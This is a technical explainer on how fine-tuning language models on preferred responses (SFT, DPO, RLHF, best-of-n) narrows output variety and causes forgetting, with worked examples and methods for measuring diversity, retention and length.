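# Fine-tuning language models on a small set of preferred responses: lost variety, length control and forgetting

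## What fine-tuning on preferred responses does, and what can be lost

Fine-tuning on preferred responses is a late stage in training a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer takes a model that has already learned from a very large body of text and trains it on a much smaller set of responses that people, a scoring model or an automatic checker rated above the alternatives. This makes the model produce similar responses more often. Its answers usually improve, but it may also give fewer kinds of answer to the same request and get worse at tasks that the new training set did not contain.

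### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the response ends. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 therefore has probability 0.18.

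Suppose a model answers the request "Tell me a joke" with four kinds of response: puns (A) with probability 0.4, knock-knock jokes (B) with probability 0.3, short anecdotes (C) with probability 0.2 and absurd one-liners (D) with probability 0.1. Each kind is a generation mode, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the wordings that belong to it. Over a hundred separate requests, the model would produce about 40 puns and 10 absurd one-liners. Users can sharpen or flatten the probabilities without training by changing a setting called temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, lower values favour the most likely tokens, and higher values make the others more likely.

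A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining, the long first stage of learning to predict text. It continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then produced unrelated calendar entries and scraps of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave the name and the dates of the presidency, then stopped.

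### Where preferred responses come from

People can write the preferred responses. To make OpenAI's InstructGPT models from GPT-3, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 training prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, modern sets are larger, often with millions of examples, some written by people and some by machines.

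A developer can get preferred responses more cheaply from the model itself. The developer samples several responses to each prompt, has people or a reward model (a network trained to predict human ratings) score them, and keeps the best. Responses sampled from the current model are called on-policy data, while responses from human writers or another model are called off-policy.

The remaining source of preferred responses is comparisons. A labeler sees two or more responses to a prompt and picks the better one, and the chosen response in each pair counts as preferred. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine responses at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. "Preferred" here means only that a labeler judged the response better than the other one in the pair. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a second labeler would have reversed roughly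 one choice in four.

### Fitting the responses

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) treats each preferred response as a target. The cross-entropy loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and training lowers the total over the response. If each mode in the joke example were a single response, the loss would be −ln 0.4, or 0.92, on A and −ln 0.1, or 2.30, on D. Probabilities must add up to 1, so when SFT raises the probability of A, the combined probability of B, C and D falls by the same amount, even though no training example marks them as bad.

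Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of chosen and rejected responses and needs no separate reward model. For each response, it measures the change in log-probability from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point. The loss falls as the gap between the chosen response's change and the rejected one's grows. Suppose A is chosen, C is rejected, and β, which scales the gap, is 0.1. The loss starts at 0.693. If A rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and C falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the loss drops to 0.640. If A instead falls to 0.3 while C falls to 0.1, the loss still drops, to 0.673, because the formula uses only the gap. Some developers therefore add an SFT term on the chosen response to help keep its probability from falling.

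In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model on the comparisons. The language model then writes responses of its own, the reward model gives each one a score, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more likely; Ouyang and colleagues used one called proximal policy optimization (PPO). A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and hard optimization against it can produce text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For a response y, the quantity to maximize is

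reward(y) − β × log( p_new(y) / p_ref(y) ),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues set it at 0.02.

### KL divergence, in both orders

Averaged over the responses that the new model produces, the logarithm in that penalty is a KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), the usual measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q over the same responses,

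KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × log( P(y) / Q(y) ).

The KL divergence between two distributions P and Q is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. It is not a true distance, because swapping P and Q generally changes the result. Reverse KL, the order used in the penalty, puts the model being trained first, while forward KL puts the fixed distribution first.

The joke example shows how much the order can matter. The reference model's probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the logarithms are natural.

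| Fine-tuned model: A, B, C, D | Reverse KL (new model first) | Forward KL (reference first) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.77 | 1.50 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.92 | infinite |

Reverse KL weights each mode by its probability under the new model, so modes that the new model has nearly abandoned contribute little. Forward KL uses the old probabilities instead. In the middle row, B therefore has a weight of 0.3 and alone adds 0.3 × ln 30, or 1.02, to the forward KL. In the bottom row, the new model produces only puns, yet the reverse KL is still finite, at 0.92.

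The same asymmetry appears in real training runs. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for language models, measured both forward and reverse KL while varying the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty reduced reverse KL drastically, but forward KL fell much more slowly and stayed disproportionately high, as expected when a model drops some of its modes.

Lambert shows that minimizing the SFT loss is the same as minimizing forward KL with the training responses as the fixed distribution. This pushes the model to cover everything in the training set, but it does not protect abilities of the reference model that the training set leaves out.

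### Narrowing, forgetting and the alignment tax

Narrowing happens when a model loses some of the modes it could generate for a prompt, or concentrates probability on a few of them. A mode can be a particular joke, method, stance, format or length. Catastrophic forgetting is a large drop in performance, caused by new training, on tasks the model could do before. It can follow any new training, including training unrelated to preferences, such as on tax law or French verse. The alignment tax is the general capability a model loses when developers train it towards human preferences. This loss may be only a point or two on a reading test, which is too small to call catastrophic.

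Suppose that a fine-tuned model now answers the joke request with the same pun 97 times in 100, while its score on a set of mathematics problems stays at 80%. It has narrowed and has forgotten nothing. A test that asks each question once would miss the change, and so would most users. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on the web, explains the persistence of the problem in this way: the gain in quality is plain in a single answer, and the loss of variety appears only across many. ("Mode collapse" is the common name for severe narrowing.)

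A model can forget without narrowing. For example, it might still spread its jokes over all four kinds and vary its prose, but pass only 20% of a set of programming tests, down from 60% before fine-tuning. If the training aimed at human preferences, the 40-point drop is also alignment tax. Sampling more answers to the joke prompt would not reveal this drop.

A loss of variety can be an improvement. Suppose the prompt is a mathematics problem, where A, B and C are sound methods and D is a common mistake. Fine-tuning removes D and leaves the others in their old proportions, at about 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22. The number of modes falls from four to three, and KL divergence is nonzero in both directions (forward KL is infinite), but the model has only stopped giving wrong answers. If fine-tuning had also moved nearly all the probability of B and C to A, accuracy would still be 100%, but the model would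 have lost sound methods. Neither a fall in variety nor a rise in accuracy shows whether good answers were lost, so it is necessary to check which answers disappeared.

### From early networks to InstructGPT

Forgetting has been known for much longer. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on sums involving the number one, then on sums involving two, and found that it forgot the first set as it learned the second. A network stores everything it learns in the same weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, so an update that helps with one task can overwrite what the network learned for another.

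InstructGPT drew wide attention to the alignment tax. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters (another word for weights), to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. But Ouyang and colleagues found that the models trained by PPO scored lower than GPT-3 on several public tests of language skills. To remedy this, they mixed in pretraining data by pairing each update from the reward with an update that raised the probability of text from GPT-3's original training set. They called this variant PPO-ptx, and it is the version known as InstructGPT. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and "few-shot" means that the prompt contained worked examples.

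| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, few-shot (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| SQuADv2, no examples (F1) | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP, few-shot (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| DROP, no examples (F1) | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| French to English, few-shot (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |

When the prompt includes worked examples, PPO-ptx recovers all of the loss on SQuADv2 and most of it on DROP and translation. Without them, it scores barely half as high as GPT-3 on DROP, so whether a remedy looks complete can depend on the prompt.

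Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler fix, a stronger KL penalty. On their 1.3-billion-parameter model, they raised β to 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, with the original GPT-3 as the reference. The skills still did not fully return, and the reward fell sharply. The penalty compares the two models only on responses to the fine-tuning prompts, which contained little that resembled the reading tests, so the model could still move away from GPT-3 on those tests.

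### "Mysteries of mode collapse" and its correction

The best-known early description of narrowing is *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post that the AI safety company Conjecture published on 8 November 2022. It compared text-davinci-002, an instruction-following model that OpenAI sold access to, with davinci, the original GPT-3. When asked "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, text-davinci-002 answered almost identically each time that there was no one answer to the question. It often gave a single next token more than 99% of the probability. The base model's answers varied widely.

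Random numbers made a cleaner test, because nobody would rate one number above another. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42. The fine-tuned model, text-davinci-002, strongly favoured 97. With other wordings of the prompt, the favoured number changed, and its probability ranged from about 10% to about 70%. Some variety remained, though. When the prompt imitated a Python programming session, text-davinci-002 spread its probability more evenly than davinci did.

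In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, raising the temperature did not restore varied, sensible answers, which suggests that fine-tuning had done more than lower the effective temperature. At 1.4 the answers to "are bugs real?" hardly changed, and at 1.9 they were nonsense, with no range of sensible alternatives in between. Editing the text did not easily break the pattern either. When the model continued from an answer partly rewritten by hand, it often worked its way back to the same closing sentence, once word for word.

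The post was first titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", but RLHF was not the cause. On 19 November, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reported that text-davinci-002 had not been trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's documentation listed it among models that had received supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations written by people and on model samples that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. The post's observations still stand, but they are evidence about SFT on preferred responses rather than RLHF, which many readers had in mind.

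They are also observations of one model on hand-picked prompts. The author thought that text-davinci-002 probably descended from another OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, and not from davinci, which makes the comparison imperfect. This matters little, at least for random numbers, because code-davinci-002 behaved much like davinci on them.

Reinforcement learning can narrow a model too. The original post retells an anecdote from Paul Christiano, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, about a model that the company had accidentally trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. It is less clear that reinforcement learning narrows models more than SFT does. A reply from 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in models trained with RLHF, and in some cases found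 that an RLHF model's outputs were more varied than the base model's.

A test in the InstructGPT paper gives similar evidence, although Ouyang and colleagues ran it to measure bias. They gave each model two versions of a sentence that differed only in a pronoun, and scored how evenly it divided its probability between them, from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for an even split. GPT-3 scored 0.735, the SFT model 0.503, the PPO model 0.618 and PPO-ptx 0.737, so the SFT model concentrated its probability the most. But it had also trained on its demonstrations sixteen times, whereas the PPO models started from a version trained on them twice, with some pretraining text mixed in. The gap may therefore be due as much to repetition as to the choice of method.

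## Measuring variety and retained skill before and after training

To find out how much variety and skill a model has lost in fine-tuning, a developer needs to take the same measurements on the reference model before training and on each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. The developer should record many responses to each of a set of open-ended prompts, the lengths of the responses, and scores on tests unrelated to the training data. The prompts, sampling settings and scoring have to stay the same throughout.

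Many evaluations don't measure variety. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, reviewed 67 benchmark papers from two recent conferences and found that over 90% judged a model by a single response or its best one. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, describes a system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the variety of its output fell by a factor of 6.5. That account is second-hand, but it fits the earlier example of a model that keeps its mathematics score but tells only one joke.

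In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) used a broader set of tests. They measured variety on story and open-ended prompts, reasoning on mathematics problems, safety on harmful requests, and knowledge on two multiple-choice tests, ARC and MMLU. Because their main training data were general instructions, ARC and MMLU mostly showed how much the models had kept from pretraining.

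### Collision probability

Collision probability is the chance that two independent responses to one prompt belong to the same mode. If mode i has probability p_i, then

C = Σ p_i².

For the joke model, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, C is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. Its inverse, 3.33, is called the effective number of modes because a model with 3.33 equally likely modes would repeat itself as often. If fine-tuning changes the probabilities to 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, C rises to 0.54 and the effective number falls to 1.86, even though all four kinds of joke still occur.

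Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare a model with a target distribution through the collision ratio,

R = C(model) / C(target).

The target is whatever the model should match, such as the answers of a human population. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as the target, a higher ratio means it is less varied, and a lower ratio means it is more varied. With the original joke model as the target, the fine-tuned model has R = 0.54 / 0.30, or about 1.8.

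The ratio compares only the amount of variety. A model with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 also has C = 0.30, so R is 1 even though absurd one-liners have replaced puns as the most likely mode. A developer should therefore also record the share of each mode.

Skobelev and colleagues measured R on three large opinion surveys. They gave four small instruction-tuned models a description of a demographic group, a question and the possible answers, then compared the models' probabilities with the answers of real people in that group. Three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, so their answers had roughly one-third to two-thirds of the human variety. The fourth model's median ratio was closer to 1. On programming problems, the four ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models varied more than the human programmers.

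Estimating C from samples takes some care. Squaring the observed shares counts every response as a match with itself, and with ten samples from the joke model this gives 0.37 on average, not 0.30. The remedy is to count only pairs of separate responses. If m_a of m responses fall in mode a, the estimate is

Σ m_a(m_a − 1) / ( m(m − 1) ).

If ten jokes split into groups of 5, 3, 1 and 1, the chance that two picked at random without replacement come from the same group is 26/90, or 0.29. This has to be calculated for each prompt separately and then averaged, because pooling the answers would make a model with one fixed answer to each of a hundred prompts look highly varied.

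Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities cannot exceed the square root of KL(target‖model), the divergence described in the previous section. This limit is useful only for a model already close to its target. For the fine-tuned joke model, the divergence was 0.24, which allows a gap of up to 0.49, and the actual gap is 0.24. For the model that tells puns 97% of the time, the divergence was 1.50, which gives a limit of 1.22. That limit rules nothing out, because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

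Stories and programs almost never match word for word, so their exact collision probability is close to zero. A similarity kernel solves this by giving each pair of responses a value from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). C is then the average value over independent pairs. If puns and absurd one-liners have a similarity of 0.5, the joke model's C rises by 2 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5, from 0.30 to 0.34, and its effective number of modes falls to 2.94. For programs, Skobelev and colleagues turned each one into a tree of its grammatical parts and counted the edits needed to change one tree into another. Two trees of 20 parts each that are 10 edits apart have a similarity of 1 − 10/(20 + 20), or 0.75.

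### Comparing wording and meaning

Self-BLEU measures repeated wording. BLEU, a score from machine translation, rates a text by how many of its short word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each response against all the other responses to the same prompt and averages the results. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) notes that the computation grows with the square of the number of texts, which matters little for ten or twenty responses. A high score means repetition, so *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) reports 1 minus Self-BLEU as its measure of variety.

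A measure based only on wording gives a high variety score to the same content in new words, and a low one to the pair "The bridge is safe" and "The bridge is not safe". The error can be large. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used several measures to track the Olmo 3 models through training. On story prompts, a count of distinct word sequences, adjusted for length, rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in one fine-tuned model, while a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

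That second measure was mean embedding distance. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers, called a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when their directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. Mean embedding distance is 1 minus the average cosine over all pairs. It is low for paraphrases that Self-BLEU counts as different, but it may also be low for opposite answers to the same question because they share a topic. To detect differences of stance, Karouzos and colleagues also ran a classifier that predicts whether one response implies or contradicts another.

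*The Vendi Score* (2022) introduced a measure that uses the same similarities to estimate an effective number of different responses. Put the similarities between K responses in a K-by-K table, divide by K, and find the table's eigenvalues λ, which show how the responses spread over independent directions. The score is

exp( −Σ λ ln λ ).

The Vendi Score of K responses ranges from 1 if they are identical to K if they are entirely dissimilar. For two responses with a similarity of 0.9, the similarity matrix divided by 2 has eigenvalues of 0.95 and 0.05, and the score is the exponential of their entropy, 1.22. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends this to a family of scores that give more or less weight to common modes. When modes have nothing in common, the order-2 score is the inverse of the sum of their squared shares, which is also the formula for the effective number of modes.

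The table shows how the measures can conflict. Each row is a set of ten responses, where two responses have a similarity of 1 if they belong to the same mode and 0 if they don't.

| Responses in each mode | Number of modes | Mean distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5, 5 | 2 | 0.56 | 2.00 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.53 | 2.56 |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 4 | 0.82 | 3.92 |

Mean distance is higher for two evenly used modes than for four unevenly used ones, but the Vendi score is higher for the four. The number of modes is the same in the last two rows, so counting modes can't distinguish them.

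Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, found a similar weakness when they tested 21 embedding measures. They built datasets that differed only in the number of groups, how evenly the items were spread among them, or how far apart the groups were, and checked whether each measure ranked the datasets correctly. Mean distance, the most common choice, did worse than the Vendi score and several others. The average correlation between mean distance and the correct order was about half as high for real Wikipedia sentences as for simulated data. Mean distance also tracked the number of topics poorly with one embedding model and reasonably well with another. Each dataset held 10,000 items, so it is uncertain how far the rankings apply to ten or twenty responses to one prompt.

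### Counting useful alternatives

Zhang and colleagues use a more practical definition of difference in NoveltyBench, counting two responses as different if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as equivalent. The benchmark has 1,100 prompts that each have many good answers, such as "Tell me a riddle". The model generates ten responses to each prompt at temperature 1, and a classifier sorts them into groups of equivalent ones. The number of groups is the Distinct score.

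GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, averaged 2.88 groups out of ten. Llama 3.2 1B, a far smaller model from Meta, averaged 6.74. Distinct ignores quality, so Zhang and colleagues added a utility score. They assume a user goes on to the next response with probability 0.8 and gets nothing from a repeat. If all ten responses have a quality of 8 out of 10, the utility is 8 when they all differ and 1.8 when they are all equivalent. GPT-4o had the higher utility, 3.27 against 2.81, which means that much of the small model's variety was of little use.

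Distinct also doesn't account for how often each group occurs, as the last two rows of the table show. The classifier agreed with human labels on 79 of 100 test pairs, which makes small differences in the score hard to interpret. The classifier is designed to ignore differences in style, tone and length, so developers need other measures for those.

For tasks with a checkable answer, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. If c of n sampled responses are correct, an unbiased estimate is

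1 − (ways to choose k from the n − c wrong responses) / (ways to choose k from all n).

With 3 correct responses out of 10 and k = 5, this is 1 − 21/252, or 0.92.

Plotting pass@k against k can distinguish models with equal accuracy. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows two models with a pass@1 of 0.5, one of which improves with more tries while the other stays flat. This would happen if the first model solved every problem half the time and the second always solved the same half of the problems. At k = 10, the first would score 0.999 and the second would still score 0.5.

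As *LUMOS* (2026) points out, pass@k does not measure the variety of correct solutions, so ten copies of one correct proof get a full score. Lucky guesses also raise the score. On a question with four options, pure guessing gives a pass@10 of 0.94. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves out pure multiple-choice tests for this reason, and *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends k between 2 and 32.

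### Temperature, sample size and length

Lower temperatures reduce measured variety. If each kind of joke were a single token, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would square the four probabilities and rescale them to 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. The effective number of modes would drop from 3.33 to 2.54. When Karouzos and colleagues lowered the Olmo 3 base model's temperature from the recommended 1 to the 0.6 used in their study, mean embedding distance fell by 11% on average, a small change compared with the effect of fine-tuning. They also loosened top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens, so temperature alone may have had a larger effect. It is sensible to measure variety both at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded and at the settings that users will get.

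The number of samples affects counts the most. The joke model has four modes, but four samples include only 2.6 of them on average, ten include 3.5, and it takes about fifty to be nearly sure of seeing all four. Distinct scores from ten samples therefore can't be compared with those from twenty. The expected value of the pair estimate of collision probability doesn't change with the number of samples, although the estimate is noisy when there are few.

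The usual bootstrap for computing error bars resamples the data with replacement, which creates duplicates and makes the set look less varied than it is. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), which applied the Vendi score to 73 website designs, avoided this by drawing subsets without replacement.

Length especially affects measures of wording, because a longer response has more room for both new and repeated phrases. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) warns that scores are not meaningfully comparable when lengths differ, and recommends reporting length alongside them. Cutting every text to the length of the shortest makes the scores comparable, but discards the ends of the longer texts. If fine-tuning makes a model's answers twice as long, a change in Self-BLEU may partly reflect the extra length.

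### Separating lost answers from removed errors

Quality-filtered variety measures variety over all responses and over the correct ones alone. Together, the two measurements show whether a model has lost good answers or only errors.

Suppose the reference model tackles a mathematics problem in six ways, four of them sound methods and two of them mistakes. After fine-tuning, it uses two of the sound methods and makes neither mistake. The number of modes falls from six to two across all responses, but from four to two across correct ones. Half of the apparent loss is therefore the removal of errors, and the other half is a real loss of methods.

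Karouzos and colleagues made the same comparison with mean embedding distance. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow formatting instructions, 83% of the drop in variety remained when they counted only correct responses. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, less than 10% remained, a difference that a single figure for lost variety would have hidden.

The method needs at least two correct responses to a problem. A weak reference model may produce two only on the easier problems, while the fine-tuned model does so on nearly all of them. The two averages would then cover different sets of problems. The fairest comparison uses only problems where both models gave at least two correct responses. For prompts with no right answer, a developer can ask raters which responses are good enough and measure variety among those.

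### Learning and retention deltas

To measure forgetting, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, use two differences in accuracy:

learning delta = new-task accuracy after training − new-task accuracy before,

retention delta = average accuracy on earlier skills after training − the same average before.

A learning delta of +12 with a retention delta of −3 means the model gained 12 percentage points on the new task and lost an average of 3 points on other tasks. Joshi and colleagues average the retention delta over nine categories: programming, instruction following, truthfulness, general knowledge, common sense, working out what pronouns refer to, mathematics, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around safety training), and refusal of harmful requests. They also use the two deltas to choose between checkpoints.

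An average over nine skills can hide a large loss in one of them. Suppose one fine-tuned model loses 3 points in every category, while another gains 1 point in eight categories but falls from 60% to 25% in programming. The second model's retention delta is (8 × 1 − 35) / 9 = −3, the same as the first's, even though the first model's loss is mild and the second shows catastrophic forgetting. A developer should therefore record every category separately and look at the worst result as well as the average.

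The list of earlier skills should include any the model learned in previous rounds of fine-tuning. Joshi and colleagues trained a model first on chemistry questions and then on the use of software tools. In one run it reached 64.26% on the tool test but had catastrophically forgotten the chemistry, which the tool score alone would not have revealed. Testing both with and without worked examples in the prompt is also worthwhile, as the InstructGPT scores showed.

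Small tests give noisy scores. The tool test has only 97 questions, so each one changes the score by about a percentage point, and at 64% accuracy the standard error is about 5 points. Comparing the two models question by question reduces the noise, because both answer the same easy and hard questions. When a test is large enough, Joshi and colleagues split it in two, choose the training settings on one part and report results on the other.

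### Recording the whole distribution of lengths

Average length can also hide a loss of variety. Suppose the reference model answers five prompts in 40, 80, 150, 230 and 500 words, and the fine-tuned model answers them in 190, 195, 200, 205 and 210. Both average 200 words, but the fine-tuned model's length barely varies with the question anymore, so it gives long answers to simple questions and short answers to hard ones.

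After training, the median response length rises from 150 to 200 words, and the range of the middle three responses shrinks from 150 words to 10. It helps to measure the spread both across prompts and among repeated responses to one prompt, since a model can lose either kind of variation and keep the other.

The maximum matters because a few very long responses can raise the mean. If 98 responses have 150 words and two have 5,000, the mean is 247, although the typical response is still 150 words. The share of responses that reach the generation limit is also worth recording, because the program cuts these off before they are finished.

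A developer should also test whether the model can still write to a requested length. One way is to request answers of 50, 200 and 800 words and divide each answer's actual length by the requested length. A model that always writes 200 words gives ratios of 4, 1 and 0.25, a failure that prompts with no stated length would not reveal. The recorded lengths also help in judging quality, because raters may prefer an answer for being longer, a bias that length-controlled win rates are designed to remove.

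## Choosing the preferred responses: how many, from whom and how varied

A model's responses often become less varied after fine-tuning because the training set had little variety to begin with. Before training, the developer decides how many responses to sample for each prompt, which ones to keep, and which people or models to take them from. These choices determine the distribution that the model learns to imitate.

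### Best-of-n selection

With best-of-n selection, a developer keeps only the highest-scoring of n responses to each prompt. For Llama 3, Meta typically sampled between 10 and 30 responses per prompt, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes a smaller run that fine-tuned a model in rounds. Each round used 2,048 responses, each the best of 32.

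Suppose a reward model always scores puns (A) highest, then knock-knock jokes (B), short anecdotes (C) and absurd one-liners (D). With n = 4, the developer keeps a pun unless all four samples are something else. Each sample is something else with probability 0.6, so the share of puns among the kept responses is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 0.870. The developer keeps a knock-knock joke if the four samples include at least one knock-knock joke but no pun, which has probability 0.6⁴ − 0.3⁴, or 0.122. That leaves 0.008 for anecdotes and 0.0001 for one-liners. Selection has therefore reduced the effective number of modes from 3.33 to 1.29 before any training.

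Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the general formula. The probability of keeping response y is

F(y)ⁿ − G(y)ⁿ,

where F(y) is the chance that a single sample scores no higher than y, and G(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. They also prove that the reverse KL divergence between the kept responses and the reference model is at most

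ln n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | A | B | C | D | Effective modes | KL divergence | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 3.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.640 | 0.270 | 0.080 | 0.010 | 2.04 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.870 | 0.122 | 0.008 | 0.0001 | 1.29 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.994 | 0.006 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 1.40 |

Earlier papers often treated this bound as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues disprove that with a model that gives two responses equally often, one better than the other. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), while the bound grows without limit as n increases. The bound is close to the true value when each response is so improbable that n samples almost never contain a repeat, which is usually the case for long texts.

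Selection narrows the set only to the extent that the score depends on the kind of response, so the divergence does not measure how much variety has been lost. If the reward model scored only spelling, and all four kinds of joke were equally well spelled, best-of-4 selection would leave their shares at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the divergence over complete texts could still be close to 0.64.

Increasing n also has diminishing returns. Beirami and colleagues show that the kept response beats a fresh sample from the reference model with probability at most n/(n + 1), which is 67% for n = 2, 80% for n = 4, 91% for n = 10 and 97% for n = 32. In the joke example, going from four samples to ten raises this maximum by 11 percentage points and removes about 95% of the knock-knock jokes that remained with four.

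### Raters who prefer familiar text

The example assumed that the most common kind of joke always gets the highest score. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, give a reason to expect something like this. Raters have a typicality bias, a preference for familiar and predictable text over equally good text that is less familiar. Psychologists have found that people like things more after seeing them before, and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measure typicality by the probability that a base model gives to a response, and write the rater's score as

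score(y) = true quality(y) + α × log p_base(y) + noise.

If α is above zero, the more typical of two equally good responses gets the higher score on average.

They tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The response with the higher probability under a base model tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. As a response's advantage in probability rose from one standard deviation below the mean to one above, its chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points.

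Zhang, Yu and colleagues also tested 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets on five smaller base models. The preferred response was the more probable one in 52% to 62% of pairs, against 50% by chance. In one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, the ratings came from GPT-4 rather than people, and the figure was 57% to 61%. Replacing human raters with a model therefore may not remove the preference for more probable responses.

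Some of this may not be bias. One of two equally correct answers can be clearer or better organized, and clear writing may also be more probable under a base model. The four extra datasets did not allow a comparison at equal correctness, so some of the excess there may come from right answers being more predictable than wrong ones.

A mild bias can have a large effect once a reward model has learned it. Suppose all the jokes are equally good, and apply a weight of 0.57 to the probabilities of the four kinds. The 0.57 was estimated from average log-probabilities per token, so it does not carry over exactly. Raters would prefer a pun to a knock-knock joke in 54% of comparisons, and to an absurd one-liner in 69%. If a developer sampled two jokes per prompt and kept the one that a rater preferred, the shares would become 0.44, 0.31, 0.18 and 0.07. The effective number of modes would fall only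 from 3.33 to 3.07, because the raters often disagree.

A reward model trained on those comparisons would turn the 54% preference into a slightly higher score for puns. Best-of-n selection keeps the response with the highest score, however small the margin. If the scores depended only on the kind of joke, the order would always be A, B, C, D, and best-of-4 selection would produce the set with 87% puns. Scores from real reward models also depend on each joke's wording, so the effect would be weaker, but selection would still favor puns.

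The bias also matters when a developer trains directly against the reward model with a KL penalty of strength β. Among equally good responses, the ideal result gives each one a probability proportional to its reference-model probability raised to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, the power is 2, which for the joke model has the same effect as halving the temperature and leaves 2.54 effective modes. Typicality matters most where many answers are about equally good, as with jokes and stories. On a mathematics problem, differences in correctness can outweigh it.

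### How a small sample distorts variety

Even a set chosen without any preference can give a model the wrong amount of variety if the set is small. Skobelev and colleagues show why by splitting the collision gap, the model's collision probability minus the target's, into three parts. Averaged over models fitted to different samples from the same target,

average gap = variance + squared bias + 2 Σ p_i b_i.

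Here p_i is the target's probability for mode i, and b_i is the fitted models' average probability for that mode minus p_i. The variance measures how much the fitted models differ from one another. The squared bias is the sum of the b_i². The last term, alignment, is positive when the models' average errors add probability to modes already common in the target.

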